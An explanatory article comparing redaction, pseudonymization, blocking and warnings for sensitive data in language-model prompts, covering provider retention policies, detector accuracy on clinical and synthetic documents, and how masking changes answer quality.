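# Sensitive data in language model prompts: redaction, pseudonymization, blocking and warnings compared

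## What happens to sensitive data in a prompt, and the four possible responses

Large language models are programs that write text in reply to text. The best known, ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, run on computers that their providers (OpenAI, Anthropic and Google) control. The prompt is the text a person submits, along with any documents, images or code. So when a clinician pastes a patient's notes into one of these models to get a summary, the notes go to another company.

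An organisation can respond to sensitive data in a prompt in four ways. Redaction deletes each sensitive value or overwrites it with a generic mark such as [REDACTED], so nobody can recover the value from the text. Pseudonymization replaces each value with a stand-in, using the same one for the same person throughout. Blocking uses a filter outside the model to stop the whole request before any of it is sent. A warning tells the user that the prompt seems to contain sensitive data and lets them edit it or send it anyway.

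Some other measures are similar to these responses. Generalization replaces a value with a broader one, such as "Leeds" with "a city in northern England". A refusal, in which the model itself declines the task, looks much like blocking to the user, but the provider has already received the data. Some organisations instead negotiate stricter contracts, or run a model on their own machines, which changes who receives the prompt but not its content.

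### The path of a prompt

Suppose an occupational health nurse types this prompt (the patient and company are invented for this example): "Draft a letter asking Calder Ferries to shorten the shifts of Helen Marsh, born 14 March 1971, of Whitby, who has multiple sclerosis."

The text starts in a browser or app on the nurse's computer. If the clinic has a gateway, a server of its own that relays every request to an AI service, the prompt goes there next, and whoever runs the gateway can read or store it. Some gateways store nothing. The study *Utility-Preserving De-Identification for Math Tutoring* (2026) sent its model requests through a Cornell University gateway that does not log their content.

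The prompt travels encrypted from the gateway to the provider. A contractor's machine may decrypt it. For example, OpenAI uses a service of the network company Cloudflare to decrypt requests that a customer ties to the United States or Europe. The model then processes the prompt and generates the letter, while automated classifiers look for misuse. Logs from OpenAI's API, the interface through which other companies' software calls its models, can contain the prompt, the answer and the classifiers' results. OpenAI keeps these logs for up to 30 days by default, and longer if the law requires it or if it needs them to prevent harm. Some features keep separate copies, and a conversation that the customer's software stores on OpenAI's servers stays there until someone deletes it. If the model calls an outside tool, the tool operator's retention rules apply to the data the tool receives. Anthropic's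 *How long do you store my organization’s data?* gives the same 30 days for the company's API, with exceptions for legal requirements and for enforcing its usage policy.

Large customers often ask for zero data retention. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes this as a promise to keep neither prompts nor answers once the model has handled the request. Automated safety checks still run, but they report only the type and severity of a suspected problem to OpenAI's staff. Customers need OpenAI's approval first, and the company still keeps images that its scanner flags as possible child abuse material. For its most capable models, Anthropic now keeps prompts and outputs for 30 days, even for many customers who had zero retention, because some attacks only show up across many requests. This policy, *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, took effect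 on June 9, 2026. Anthropic's staff cannot read this material by default. A small group of approved reviewers can open it, for instance when a classifier flags it, and a log they cannot alter records each access. A clinic that chose its provider for zero retention may find that those terms do not cover the model it now wants.

All of this concerns business accounts. If the nurse had used a personal account, more people could have read the letter. OpenAI lets a limited number of staff and contractors read consumer chats to investigate abuse or security incidents, answer support requests, handle legal matters, and, unless the user has opted out, improve its models. Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026) says that human reviewers read a subset of chats and that Google keeps the reviewed chats for up to three years, even if the user deletes them. Google disconnects a chat from the user's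 account before contractors see it, but this does not remove names from the text of the chat. If the user turns off the setting that saves activity, Google keeps new chats for 72 hours, and reviewers may still see some of them for safety reasons. Both companies advise users not to enter confidential information they would not want a reviewer to see.

A provider may also use old chats to train later models. According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* (2026), the company may train on consumer chats unless the user opts out, and an opt-out covers only new conversations. It does not train on business or API data by default. According to Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*, consumers who let the company train on their chats agree to storage in de-identified form for up to five years. Changing the setting later does not remove the data from models that Anthropic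 has already trained.

Anyone with the legal power to demand records, such as a court, can obtain whatever a provider or gateway has kept. Logs also leak by accident. *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (Tran, Lu and colleagues, 2025) notes that the chatbot company WotNot exposed more than 340,000 private chat logs in December 2024 through an unprotected cloud system. In August 2025, researchers found that Google's search engine was listing ChatGPT conversations that users had shared by mistake, some containing passport numbers and medical records.

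### Where a filter can sit

A filter prevents disclosure only if it works before the text leaves machines that the user or the employer trusts. *Privacy in Context Is Being Overlooked in the Age of General-Purpose LLMs* (Ganesh, More and colleagues, 2026) calls these machines the trusted local environment, which can extend beyond one laptop. If a bank routes its staff's prompts through its own servers, those servers are part of the environment. The connection to the provider and the model are outside it.

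The earliest place to filter a prompt is on the user's own device, with a browser extension or a small program between the browser and the provider. *SurrogateShield* (Jathanna, 2026) describes such a filter, which does all its detection locally and sends nothing until it has replaced every value it found. However, a filter in one browser does not protect prompts sent from the same person's phone.

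A filter at the company gateway applies one set of rules to every application that connects through it. It also processes every prompt in plain text, so the gateway becomes a store of sensitive data if it keeps logs. Some companies have the gateway call a specialised cloud service to find personal data. Jathanna objects that this sends the raw text to a remote server, which is the exposure the filter should prevent. The objection is correct, but it matters less to a clinic that already keeps its patient records with the same cloud company.

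Filters on the provider's side run after the data has been disclosed, but they can still limit what happens to it. OpenAI, for example, tries to reduce the personal information in its training data. The last place to intervene is the model, which can protect the data only by refusing the request, and by then the prompt may already be in the logs.

With pseudonymization, the filter also has to process the answer. It keeps a mapping table, a local list that links each stand-in to its real value, and uses it to restore the real values before the user sees the answer. Replacing values on the way out and restoring them on the way back is called a round trip. This is harder in long conversations because chat programs usually resend the earlier messages with each new one. If those include answers with the real names restored, the provider receives the names. Jathanna's program therefore keeps two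 histories, one with real values for the screen and one with stand-ins for the provider.

### The example sentence under each response

The nurse's sentence could reach the model in any of these forms.

| Treatment | What the model receives |
|---|---|
| Untouched | Draft a letter asking Calder Ferries to shorten the shifts of Helen Marsh, born 14 March 1971, of Whitby, who has multiple sclerosis. |
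| Redacted | Draft a letter asking [REDACTED] to shorten the shifts of [REDACTED], born [REDACTED], of [REDACTED], who has [REDACTED]. |
| Generalized | Draft a letter asking a transport company to shorten the shifts of a woman in her fifties, from a town in northern England, who has a chronic neurological condition. |
| Placeholders | Draft a letter asking [COMPANY_1] to shorten the shifts of [PERSON_1], born [DATE_1], of [TOWN_1], who has [CONDITION_1]. |
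| Surrogates | Draft a letter asking Norwell Foods to shorten the shifts of Janet Cole, born 2 June 1969, of Ludlow, who has epilepsy. |

The two forms of pseudonymization are placeholders, which are visibly artificial and show a type and a number, and surrogates, which are realistic but false.

After redaction, the model can write only the outline of a letter because the prompt doesn't name the illness, and the nurse has to fill in the gaps by hand. The generalized version gives the model some detail to work with, but no program can reliably turn "a woman in her fifties" back into Helen Marsh. A program can swap placeholders back for the original details, but the prompt still doesn't name the illness. The surrogate version reads like an ordinary request, but the model will base its case on epilepsy, perhaps on the danger of a seizure at work. Putting "multiple sclerosis" back into the finished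 letter then leaves reasons that don't fit the diagnosis.

A sensible tool would leave the diagnosis as it is in the last two versions and rely on the other changes to hide whose diagnosis it is. Jathanna makes a similar exception for places. When someone asks for restaurants near a street address, a false town would make the answer useless, so the program only changes the house number by two to eight.

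Researchers do not agree on names for these treatments. *On the Impact of Anonymization on the Performance of Large Language Models* (Deußer, Hahnbück and colleagues, 2026) calls replacing "London" with "[CITY]" generalization, and replacing it with a numbered location label pseudonymization. The paper also tests masking, which leaves "Lo" and a row of asterisks, and replacement with a fixed random string such as "Xj92Lp". Jathanna counts a bare label like "[PERSON]" as redaction. A label without a number falls between redaction and pseudonymization, because it tells the model that a city was there but makes London and Berlin look the same. Two studies of "redaction" may disagree because they tested different treatments, which is worth checking first.

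Blocking, refusal and warnings leave the sentence as it is and change what the nurse sees. If the gateway blocks the request, the model never runs, and a notice appears in place of the letter, perhaps "This prompt contains health data and cannot leave our network". If the model refuses, the nurse gets a polite reply that it cannot help with a named person's medical details. Few users will notice the difference between a block and a refusal, but after a refusal Helen Marsh's diagnosis is on the provider's servers, and perhaps in its logs for 30 days. A warning appears before sending if the prompt seems to contain a name and a diagnosis, and the nurse can edit the prompt or send it anyway.

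### Identifiers and company secrets

Helen Marsh's name is close to what privacy specialists call a direct identifier, a value that points to one person on its own, such as a health number or a full name with an address. Whether a name without an address identifies someone depends on the setting. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, notes in *How do we ensure anonymisation is effective?* that a surname like Smith may be enough to pick someone out at work but not in the general population.

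Her date of birth, town and employer are quasi-identifiers, details that identify someone only in combination. *SP 800-188* (2023), from the US standards institute NIST, defines a quasi-identifier as a variable that can identify an individual "through association with other information". That information may be just what colleagues know. Someone at Calder Ferries who reads about an employee from Whitby, born on 14 March 1971, does not need the name to identify her. This is why the ICO warns that removing direct identifiers is not enough, and why the law has its own tests for when text counts as anonymous.

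Quasi-identifiers are also harder to find than names. NIST notes that free text can contain both, and that finding them takes knowledge of the field. Jathanna's program looks for ten risky combinations, such as postcode with date of birth and gender. When it finds one, it shows a warning and then replaces the values whether or not the user agrees.

The diagnosis is usually the information that needs hiding, and the identifiers link it to her. If the illness is rare enough, the diagnosis also becomes a quasi-identifier.

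Some prompts contain no personal data but are still secret. Suppose a lawyer types: "Our client will go up to £41 million for the Hull site; suggest an opening offer." The figure is sensitive because the seller does not know it, but nothing in the wording shows that. Tools for detecting personal data are not designed to catch such secrets. The written instruction for the detector in *Operationalizing Data Minimization for Privacy-Preserving LLM Prompting* (2025), for example, covers financial details only when they are about a real person, so it excludes the client's maximum price.

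Catching the £41 million requires a different tool, one that can compare the prompt with the company's own material. *OneShield* (2025) describes a filter system with both kinds of detector. One group finds personal data with rules, text patterns and small classifiers, and recommends whether to mask, redact or block it. Another matches text against a company's documents and knowledge bases, and could catch the price if it appears in an indexed file. If the partners settled the price by phone that morning, it won't be in any file, and only the lawyer can know to keep it out of the prompt.

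### Three questions for every response

Once any real values are back in place, the fair way to judge an answer is to compare it with the one the model would have given to the untouched prompt. A letter fails this test if it argues from the wrong illness, however well it reads, or if the nurse has to retype half of it. A blocked prompt produces no answer to compare.

Re-identification means working out who someone is from text whose identifiers a tool has removed or replaced. A reviewer or anyone else along the prompt's path could do this, as could a stranger who finds a leaked log, and they may already know things about the person that the filter's designer did not think of. For a secret like the £41 million, the risk is that a reader could still work out the fact.

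After a block or warning, the nurse may wait for permission, delete the surname by hand and try again, or click past the warning because the last ten were false alarms. The nurse may also open a chatbot on a personal phone. Security staff call this shadow AI, the use of an unapproved AI tool for work. The unedited sentence then goes to a consumer service, where a reviewer may read it and, depending on the account's settings, the provider may use it to train a later model. The clinic's records show only that it blocked a prompt.

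## Finding the sensitive data before the prompt is sent

Redaction, pseudonymization, blocking and warnings all start with a detector, a program that marks which parts of a prompt are sensitive. If the detector misses a person's name, the name goes to the provider, whichever of the four the filter uses. Detectors match patterns, label words with a small model trained for the job, or pass the text to a language model with instructions on what to look for. Most filters combine at least two of these.

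Researchers score a detector on recall, the share of the sensitive values present that it finds, and precision, the share of the values it flags that are sensitive. A detector that flagged every word would have perfect recall, but removing everything it flagged would make the prompt useless.

### Patterns and checksums

A pattern describes the format of a value. The NHS number, which identifies patients in England and Wales, has ten digits, so the simplest pattern for it is any run of ten digits, with or without spaces. Many order numbers also fit this pattern. To tell them apart, the detector can use a checksum, which tests whether the last digit matches a value calculated from the others.

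The NHS Data Dictionary gives the rule. Take 943 476 5870, the example in the documentation of *stdnum.gb.nhs*, a software module that validates these numbers. No patient has it, because numbers starting with 9 are for test systems, according to UK-FCI's *About NHS Numbers*. Multiply the first nine digits by 10, 9, 8 and so on down to 2, and add the results:

9×10 + 4×9 + 3×8 + 4×7 + 7×6 + 6×5 + 5×4 + 8×3 + 7×2 = 308

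Dividing 308 by 11 leaves a remainder of 0. Subtracting the remainder from 11 gives 11, which the rule writes as a check digit of 0. The tenth digit is 0, so the number passes, but 943 476 5871 fails because its tenth digit is 1.

The NHS number checksum removes most false alarms, but about one random ten-digit number in eleven passes by chance. An NHS number with one mistyped digit always fails the checksum, so a detector that ignores numbers with a wrong check digit will miss it, even though nine correct digits next to a name still reveal a lot. Hsu and Berlin (2026), in *Broad and Efficient PII Detection with Unified Labels*, therefore flag any number whose surrounding words show what it is, valid or not, and leave the checksum to a later step.

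Patterns run very quickly. In *Redacting Personal Data*, Yashwant, Sharma and colleagues (2026) timed a set of them at 0.20 milliseconds per document on 100 invented résumés. Together with a search for the applicant's name, which the system already had, the patterns removed 800 of 900 personal values. The other 100 were the names of referees, which the patterns missed because a name like "Greta Fontaine" has the same shape as a company name.

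### Trained recognisers

Finding names requires a model that uses the surrounding words. OpenAI's Privacy Filter is a free model that does this and is small enough for a laptop (de Bourcy, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues, 2026, *Model Card for OpenAI Privacy Filter*). The program splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model scores each token against 33 labels. One label means that the token is not sensitive. The other 32 cover eight types of data, such as private people, phone numbers and passwords. Each type has four labels, for a token that begins a value, continues it, ends it or is the whole value. A decoder then looks for the best overall sequence of labels, so it cannot mark the end of a name without marking its beginning. In the nurse's prompt, "Helen" should be labeled as the beginning of a person's name and "Marsh" as the end. Users can adjust the decoder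 to mark the start of a value more readily, which finds more sensitive data but raises more false alarms.

These models depend heavily on context. In simple English test sentences, the filter found 86% of values that followed a clue such as "This is my home landline number", 71% of those that came before the clue, and 58% of those with no clue. For phone numbers, recall was 92% with a clue in front and 32% without one. The filter found 67% of values with digits spelled out as words and 63% of those with odd spacing. Its developers warn that it may also miss uncommon names and initials. In eleven other languages, its recall was at least 13 points lower than in English.

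A recogniser also learns the formats in its training data, which may differ from those a particular hospital uses. Kuo, Soltan and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking transformer-based models for medical record de-identification*, tested nine tools on 3,650 records from one group of hospitals in Oxford. One of them, AnonCAT, found only 24% of phone numbers, because it did not recognise the hospitals' internal extensions and bleep numbers. After the team trained it on 365 of the hospitals' records, it found 99%, but its recall for names dropped from 98% to 79%, perhaps because the new training overwrote some of what it had learned before.

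Recognisers are rarely too slow to use. Yashwant and colleagues also ran Presidio, a widely used open-source tool, first developed by Microsoft, that combines patterns with a recogniser. Presidio took 38 milliseconds per résumé and a stripped-down combination took 13, while the language model call that followed took about nine seconds. Both combinations caught all 900 values, but the résumés shared one layout and drew on only five referees' names, so the perfect score is weak evidence of how well either would work on real documents.

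### Language models as detectors

A language model can find sensitive data using a written description of what counts as sensitive. Palacios, Neeley and colleagues (2026), in *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI*, told eight models to return a clinical note word for word with every identifier replaced by a placeholder. Burkin (2026), in *A local language model layered with rule-based and neural detectors*, had a model return only a list of the identifiers it found. An ordinary program then located each one in the note and discarded any text the model had made up, so the model could not rewrite the note. This guards against errors like the one Kuo and colleagues found when they gave the task to Gemma 7B, a small model from 2024, which added medical history that was not in the record.

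A language model has the advantage of using meaning to identify sensitive data. *PRvL* (Garza, Kotal and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "Jordan", which may be a person or a country. Adding a new type of identifier also takes only a sentence in the model's instructions, while a recogniser would need new training examples.

Using a language model is much slower, though. When Palacios and colleagues timed their systems on 49 notes, a recogniser with patterns finished in 3.5 seconds, while the language models took between 3 and 62 minutes and cost between $0.0009 and $0.044 per note. Those models ran in a cloud service, under a contract that barred it from keeping the notes. Burkin's model ran on a single graphics card and took 0.4 seconds for a short nursing note and 7.5 seconds for a discharge summary, a delay that a nurse would notice.

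### Combining the layers

Programs that combine detectors usually remove everything that any of them flags. Where two findings overlap, the program by Yashwant and colleagues keeps the one that starts first, or the longer one if they start together. It also needs a list of words to ignore, because the recogniser mislabelled the "jack" in "pallet jack" as a person. Burkin's program stops completely if one detector crashes, so that a document is not treated as clean because a detector failed.

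Burkin measured what each layer contributes, using US hospital nursing notes whose real identifiers had been replaced with realistic fakes. The table shows the results on the half of the notes used for development, which contained 844 identifiers.

| Detector | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Patterns alone | 25.7% | 87.1% |
| Clinical recogniser alone | 87.0% | 58.3% |
| Local language model alone | 95.6% | 87.6% |
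| Recogniser and language model | 98.7% | 57.1% |
| All three | 98.7% | 56.2% |

The language model found most of the identifiers. The recogniser added mainly place names, along with many false alarms. The patterns added nothing measurable, but Burkin kept them because they behave the same way every time. On the other half of the notes, the full combination missed 10 of 889 identifiers. The best-known trained model in the comparison, from Stanford and Penn, missed 35. Deid, a much older rule-based tool whose developers built it on these same notes, missed 24.

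When Burkin showed the language model its own findings and told it to drop the mistakes, recall fell by almost 25 points. Checking worked better when the model could only overrule the recogniser and could not change any places or organisations.

OpenAI's Privacy Filter found only 33% of the identifiers in the nursing notes, although it scores 98% on a public benchmark. Part of the gap is probably because the filter looks for dates that identify a private person, such as a date of birth, whereas the hospital labels follow US health privacy rules, which also cover dates of treatment.

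### From recall to leaked documents

A detector with high recall can still leave sensitive data in a document, and the sender needs to know whether it has. *Reversible Pseudonymisation of Documents Sent to External LLMs* (Beskorovainyi, 2026) measured both recall and whether anything was left in a document, in UK English and Russian. Beskorovainyi also built pii-roundtrip, the engine that performed best, and tested only synthetic documents. A program generated 1,000 documents in each language, made up of contracts, certificates, business letters, HR documents and discharge summaries. About 40% of them contained typos, double spaces and unusual number formats. In these documents, some identifiers were written out in words, had dots between the digits, or had one digit wrong.

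The existing tools were Presidio, Privacy Filter, GLiNER Guard Omni (a recogniser for English and Russian), Prompt Anonymizer (built on Presidio) and pii-guard, which handles only Russian. Beskorovainyi ran them with their documented settings and added a baseline that used only patterns. The table gives the UK results, where "identifiers" are NHS numbers, National Insurance numbers, bank card numbers and international account numbers.

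| Tool | Identifiers found | Names, addresses, organisations found | Documents with a whole value left | Documents with any value not fully masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| pii-roundtrip | 100.0% | 99.98% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| GLiNER Guard Omni | 95.4% | 88.9% | 58.3% | 83.5% |
| Presidio | 92.5% | 58.5% | 61.1% | 100.0% |
| Privacy Filter | 95.7% | 84.4% | 81.1% | 96.8% |
| Prompt Anonymizer | 68.1% | 51.5% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
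| Patterns only | 90.7% | 0.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |

The fourth column is the document leak rate, the share of documents in which a tool left at least one whole value. An address with its postcode removed but its town left in doesn't count as a leak here, though it counts as a failure in the last column. This is why Presidio can miss so many names and addresses and still come close to GLiNER Guard in the fourth column. The best existing tool had a leak rate of 58% on the UK documents, and the best one for Russian had a rate of 61%.

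Typos and odd formats made GLiNER Guard and Presidio leak much more often. GLiNER Guard leaked sensitive data in 38% of the clean UK documents and 86% of the noisy ones, and Presidio's figures were similar. Privacy Filter leaked in about 81% of both, mostly because it has no category for organisations. Excluding organisations lowers its overall rate to 33%. GLiNER Guard also removed full names but missed the same person in a signature or a short form such as a title and surname.

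Pii-roundtrip runs on top of GLiNER Guard and pii-guard. It adds checksum rules, recognises numbers written as words, and removes every later mention of a value it has found once. This last addition is simple, and any filter could copy it. Pii-roundtrip also restores the real values in the answer, which worked better in English than in Russian. The 0.2% is harder to rely on, because Beskorovainyi developed the engine over six earlier rounds of documents from the same generator, and the engine and the generator share their checksum code. The final test files and rules were, however, published in advance. On texts that NVIDIA had synthesised, the engine missed 1.7% of names, addresses and organisations, against 0.02% on its own generator's documents, even though one of its components had trained on part of the NVIDIA data.

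A little arithmetic explains why good recall produces so many leaks. If a detector finds each value with probability r, and its misses are independent, it finds all n values in a document with probability rⁿ. The UK documents held on average 12.6 identifiers and 13.2 names, addresses and organisations. For GLiNER Guard that gives

0.954^12.6 × 0.889^13.2 ≈ 0.55 × 0.21 ≈ 0.12

so about 88% of documents should keep some value that the tool has not fully masked. The measured figure was 83.5%. It is lower because misses cluster. A noisy document may account for several, and a document with two misses counts once.

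For only 2% of documents to contain a missed value, at 25.8 values per document, r would have to be 0.98^(1/25.8), or about 99.92%, which is one miss in nearly 1,300 values. GLiNER Guard currently misses about two per document. A tool that only just met Beskorovainyi's targets of 99% for identifiers and 95% for the rest would, by the same calculation, leave something visible in about 55% of the documents. The risk is lower for short prompts because they contain fewer values. The nurse's sentence has three values of the harder kind (Helen Marsh, Calder Ferries and Whitby), and at 88.9% recall there is a 30% chance that at least one gets through.

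Misses can cluster more strongly in real text. In the hospital notes that Palacios and colleagues used, with about 53 labelled identifiers each, DeepSeek V3.2 found 98.3% of the identifiers. If its misses were independent, it would have found every identifier in 40% of the notes, but it did so in about 60%. No model did so in more than 65%.

### When the answer key is wrong

All these recall figures are measured against labels made by people, who miss some sensitive values. In the Oxford study, two clinicians labelled each record. Judged by a senior colleague's labels, one clinician found 98.6% of the identifying words, and every disagreement came from someone overlooking a word. The best tool, a Microsoft service, found 95.0%.

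Palacios and colleagues found a larger gap. Three trained annotators had marked 5,322 identifiers in 100 notes from the cancer service of Texas Children's Hospital. With standard instructions, the best language model overall, Claude Sonnet 4.6, found 96% of them. Stanford's TiDE, which combines patterns with a recogniser, found 76%, although the team had switched off its usual list of each patient's known details. (On 49 other notes from the same hospital, which mostly contained standard identifiers, TiDE had the highest recall of all.)

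Many of the identifiers the language models missed were specific to the hospital, such as the abbreviation "TCH", the names of its buildings and staff pager numbers. When the team named these categories in the instructions, Sonnet found 48 of the 61 institutional identifiers it had missed. The models also removed 414 items that the annotators had not marked, and the scoring counted these as false alarms. An expert reviewed 49 of them and found that all were real identifiers.

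The team then corrected the labels in the ten notes where models and annotators disagreed most, which added 227 identifiers to the original 1,531. Sonnet's recall on those notes with the standard instructions fell from 97.2% to 84.7%. Both percentages correspond to about 1,490 identifiers, so the model had found almost none of the new ones. With the local categories in its instructions, its recall reached 98%.

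Published recall is therefore often too high, because it leaves out values that both the tool and the annotator overlook. Precision is often too low, because a tool is penalized for finding what the annotator missed. These errors can reverse a ranking: Sonnet's standard instructions had the best combined score on the original labels and the worst on the corrected ones. The 12.5-point drop can't be generalized to all hospital notes, because the team picked the ten worst cases and the models being tested had identified the missing terms. The team also wrote the new instructions after studying the errors in these notes and did not test them on fresh ones.

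Synthetic benchmarks have the same problem. De Bourcy and colleagues found about 10,000 values that Privacy Filter had detected but a public benchmark had not labelled. Hsu and Berlin found the opposite problem in another benchmark, which labels "Don't forget to bring your YV9022888!" as containing a passport number, though the sentence doesn't mention a passport. Recall figures from different benchmarks are therefore barely comparable.

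### Setting the threshold

Most detectors give each candidate a score and flag those above a threshold. Yashwant and colleagues ran Presidio at 0.4 and Beskorovainyi ran it at 0.3, but neither threshold suits everyone. If a candidate has probability p of being sensitive, a miss does harm M and a false alarm does harm F, then flagging it is worthwhile when p × M > (1 − p) × F, or equivalently when p > F / (F + M). The threshold is 50% if a miss and a false alarm are equally harmful, and about 2% if a miss is fifty times as harmful. Detector scores are not true probabilities, so this rule only works after checking, on local documents, how often candidates with a given score are sensitive.

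The harm from a false alarm depends on what the filter does next. If the filter pseudonymizes the prompt and restores the original words in the answer, a word replaced by mistake comes back, although the model had to work without it. Redaction removes the word permanently, and in a clinical note that word may have been a symptom. If a blocking filter raises a false alarm, the user gets no answer, so blocking needs a higher detection threshold than pseudonymization.

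In Burkin's results, the combination missed 31 of the 889 identifiers in the nursing notes without the recogniser and 10 with it. Judging by the precision figures, adding the recogniser also caused about 570 extra false alarms across 1,307 notes, or about 27 for each additional identifier found. A hospital that thinks one leaked identifier is worse than 27 needless deletions should include the recogniser.

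For blocking and warnings, the threshold must also account for how rare sensitive prompts are. Suppose staff send 10,000 prompts a day and 200 contain sensitive data. A detector that catches 95% of the sensitive prompts and wrongly flags 1% of the others raises 190 correct alarms and 98 false ones. If only 20 prompts are sensitive, it raises 19 correct alarms and still about 100 false ones. Hsu and Berlin therefore set their thresholds on 100,000 real chatbot conversations, so that each detector flagged an acceptable share of ordinary traffic, and only then compared recall. A benchmark full of identifiers cannot be used to measure how often a detector will interrupt people whose prompts contain no sensitive data.

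### Testing a detector on local documents

The test needs a random sample of the documents people paste in, including every type, because a detector's accuracy can differ between types. In the Oxford study, GPT-4's combined score for precision and recall was 0.95 on general histopathology reports and 0.67 on X-ray reports from a specialist database. Two people should label the sample separately. Someone should then run several detectors on it and review everything they flag that the labels lack, which is how the missing identifiers in Texas were found. All of this has to happen on machines that are allowed to hold the data.

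It is best to adjust thresholds, stop-lists and instructions on one half of the sample and measure on the other, keeping all of one patient's or client's documents in the same half so that the detector isn't tested on names used to adjust it. Results should include the share of documents with any sensitive data left in them and the recall for each type of value, since training AnonCAT in Oxford improved recall for phone numbers but reduced it for names.

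Estimating that last figure takes a reasonable number of documents. If 150 documents show no leaks, the true leak rate is below 2% with about 95% confidence, whereas 30 clean documents only show that it is below about 10%.

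## Deleting or replacing: what each does to the quality of the answer

After a detector marks the sensitive values in a prompt, the filter deletes or replaces them, which can make the answer worse. How much worse depends on what the model needed each value for.

Suppose someone types, "Amir Qureshi lent Tom Bell £900 in March. Bell repaid Qureshi £400 in May, and in June Nadia Qureshi lent Bell £200. Who owes what?" With nothing hidden, the answer is that Bell owes Amir £500 and Nadia £200.

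### What the model loses

Redaction turns the first sentence into "[REDACTED] lent [REDACTED] [REDACTED] in [REDACTED]" and does much the same to the rest. The redacted text doesn't show how many people there are or which of them borrowed, and it leaves the model no figures to subtract. Type labels without numbers, as in "[PERSON] lent [PERSON] [AMOUNT]", help a little because they show that the message is about a loan. They still don't show that the person who repaid money in May is the one who borrowed it in March.

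Numbered placeholders solve that problem. The model can work out that [PERSON_2] owes [PERSON_1] the difference between [AMOUNT_1] and [AMOUNT_2]. Once the real values are restored, the user reads that Tom Bell owes Amir Qureshi the difference between £900 and £400, which is clumsy but correct. The model still lacks the information in the values themselves, for instance that £900 is more than £400, or that two of the people share a surname.

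Surrogates give the model a normal sentence. Replacing the names would do no harm in this message, but replacing the amounts would make the answer wrong. If the filter turns £900 into £750 and £400 into £380, the model replies that Bell owes £370. The model calculated that figure, so it isn't in the mapping table and the program doesn't correct it. The user gets a fluent answer with a figure that is £130 too low and no sign of the error.

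### Placeholders compared with deletion

Deußer and colleagues measured these losses with five models on eleven standard tests, with 6,210 questions in total. Each model answered every question twice, once as written and once after a tool replaced names, places, amounts and similar details with numbered placeholders. The team put the real values back into the answers before scoring them.

The techniques were compared on one model, GPT-4o mini, and three of the tests. The clearest result comes from MuSR, a test of multi-step reasoning over long stories, where the model scored 0.52 with redaction, 0.58 with bare labels such as [CITY] and 0.70 with numbered placeholders. Random strings and partly masked words, which also keep one value distinct from another, mostly did about as well as numbered placeholders or slightly worse. A MuSR question mentions names and other details 67 times on average,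 but only about nine different ones, so a model that can't tell who is who can't follow most of the story.

The score for the untouched stories is 0.70 in the paper's table of results and 0.73 in its text, so placeholders either left the score unchanged or lowered it by three points. The gap between placeholders and redaction is far larger than that discrepancy. Some of the drop under redaction may come from the scoring, because when the right answer is a name, no program can turn [REDACTED] back into it. The user loses the answer either way, but this part of the drop isn't evidence that the model reasoned worse.

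Placeholders did very badly on RGB, a test in which the model answers questions from a set of supplied documents, some of them irrelevant. GPT-4o mini's score fell from 0.80 to 0.32. Deußer and colleagues think the placeholders stop the model from combining information across documents, though they did not test this. RGB also has about 35 different names and details per question, compared with nine in MuSR. The model has to match the event or company in the question to the right passage, which is hard when placeholders have replaced the names in both.

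This one test accounts for more than half of every model's average loss. The table shows how much placeholders changed each model's score, in points out of 100, calculated from the published scores.

| Model | Average loss, all eleven tests | Average loss without RGB | RGB score, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 6.9 | 3.2 | 0.82 to 0.38 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6.8 | 2.7 | 0.80 to 0.32 |
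| Llama-3.1-8B | 5.2 | 2.2 | 0.69 to 0.34 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 4.3 | 2.3 | 0.63 to 0.39 |
| Teuken-7B | 2.3 | 0.3 | 0.53 to 0.31 |

Scores drop the most for the two models that score best, and Deußer and colleagues conclude that capable models rely more on specific names and details. That may be true, but a low score also has less room to fall. Teuken scored 0.00 on one test and 0.01 on another before any masking, so placeholders could hardly lower its scores there.

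On TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, four of the five models did better with placeholders. Llama gained the most, from 0.70 to 0.78, while GPT-4o mini fell from 0.61 to 0.60. The suggested explanation is that a familiar name prompts the model to repeat something false it has learned about that name. This is plausible, but masking lowered scores on nearly every other test, so the result isn't a reason to mask prompts in the hope of better answers.

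Deußer and colleagues also tried warning GPT-4o mini that the prompt was anonymized and some context might be missing, in a short and a long version. Neither made a consistent difference. However, neither version explained how the placeholders worked, for example that the same placeholder always stands for the same thing. A filter that explains its placeholders to the model might still do better.

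The study's main weakness is that the tool masked much more than personal data. In a question about solar eclipses it replaced "Earth" and "Sun", and the model picked the wrong answer. In another, the euro rose from $1.36 to $1.40, but the tool hid both prices and the model concluded that the euro had fallen. In a medical question the tool masked three of the four answer options. The scoring of that question also looks wrong, because the correct option was among the three masked ones, yet the paper counts the model's choice of the fourth as correct. A privacy filter doesn't need to hide words like "Sun", so these losses overstate how much masking personal data alone would harm the answers.

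### When an invented value misleads

Advocates of surrogates often point to how naturally the altered prompt reads. Jathanna measured how similar in meaning 1,123 prompts were to their altered versions. Prompts with surrogates scored 94.85%, and prompts with bare type labels scored 81.59%. But these scores don't measure the quality of a model's answers. The nurse's prompt would score well even with the false diagnosis that spoils the letter. Jathanna calls the measure a lower bound on usefulness, but it can't be one in a case like this.

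In *Demystifying the Privacy-Utility Trade-off in LLM Interactions*, Liu, Xie and colleagues (2026) measured how deleting or replacing sensitive statements affects the quality of answers. They collected 384 prompts that each contained exactly five sensitive statements, such as a clause about the user's health or income. They sorted the prompts into six kinds of request and the statements into seven kinds of data. Gemini 2.5 Flash deleted one statement at a time and answered the shortened prompt. A reward model, which predicts how good people would find an answer, scored the result against the answer to the full prompt. The team then repeated the test, replacing the statements with invented values instead of deleting them. They call these values "synthetic placeholders", but their examples are false facts and dummy figures, so they are surrogates.

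The biggest difference came when the user wanted the model to carry out a task and the statement was about health. Deleting the statement scored 14.04 points higher than replacing it with an invented value. Deletion raised the score by only 0.19, so the false health fact must have lowered it by nearly 14 points. The scale has no natural unit, but for comparison, the most damaging deletion that the team highlights, of facts about the user's relationships in the same kind of request, lowered the score by 14.25.

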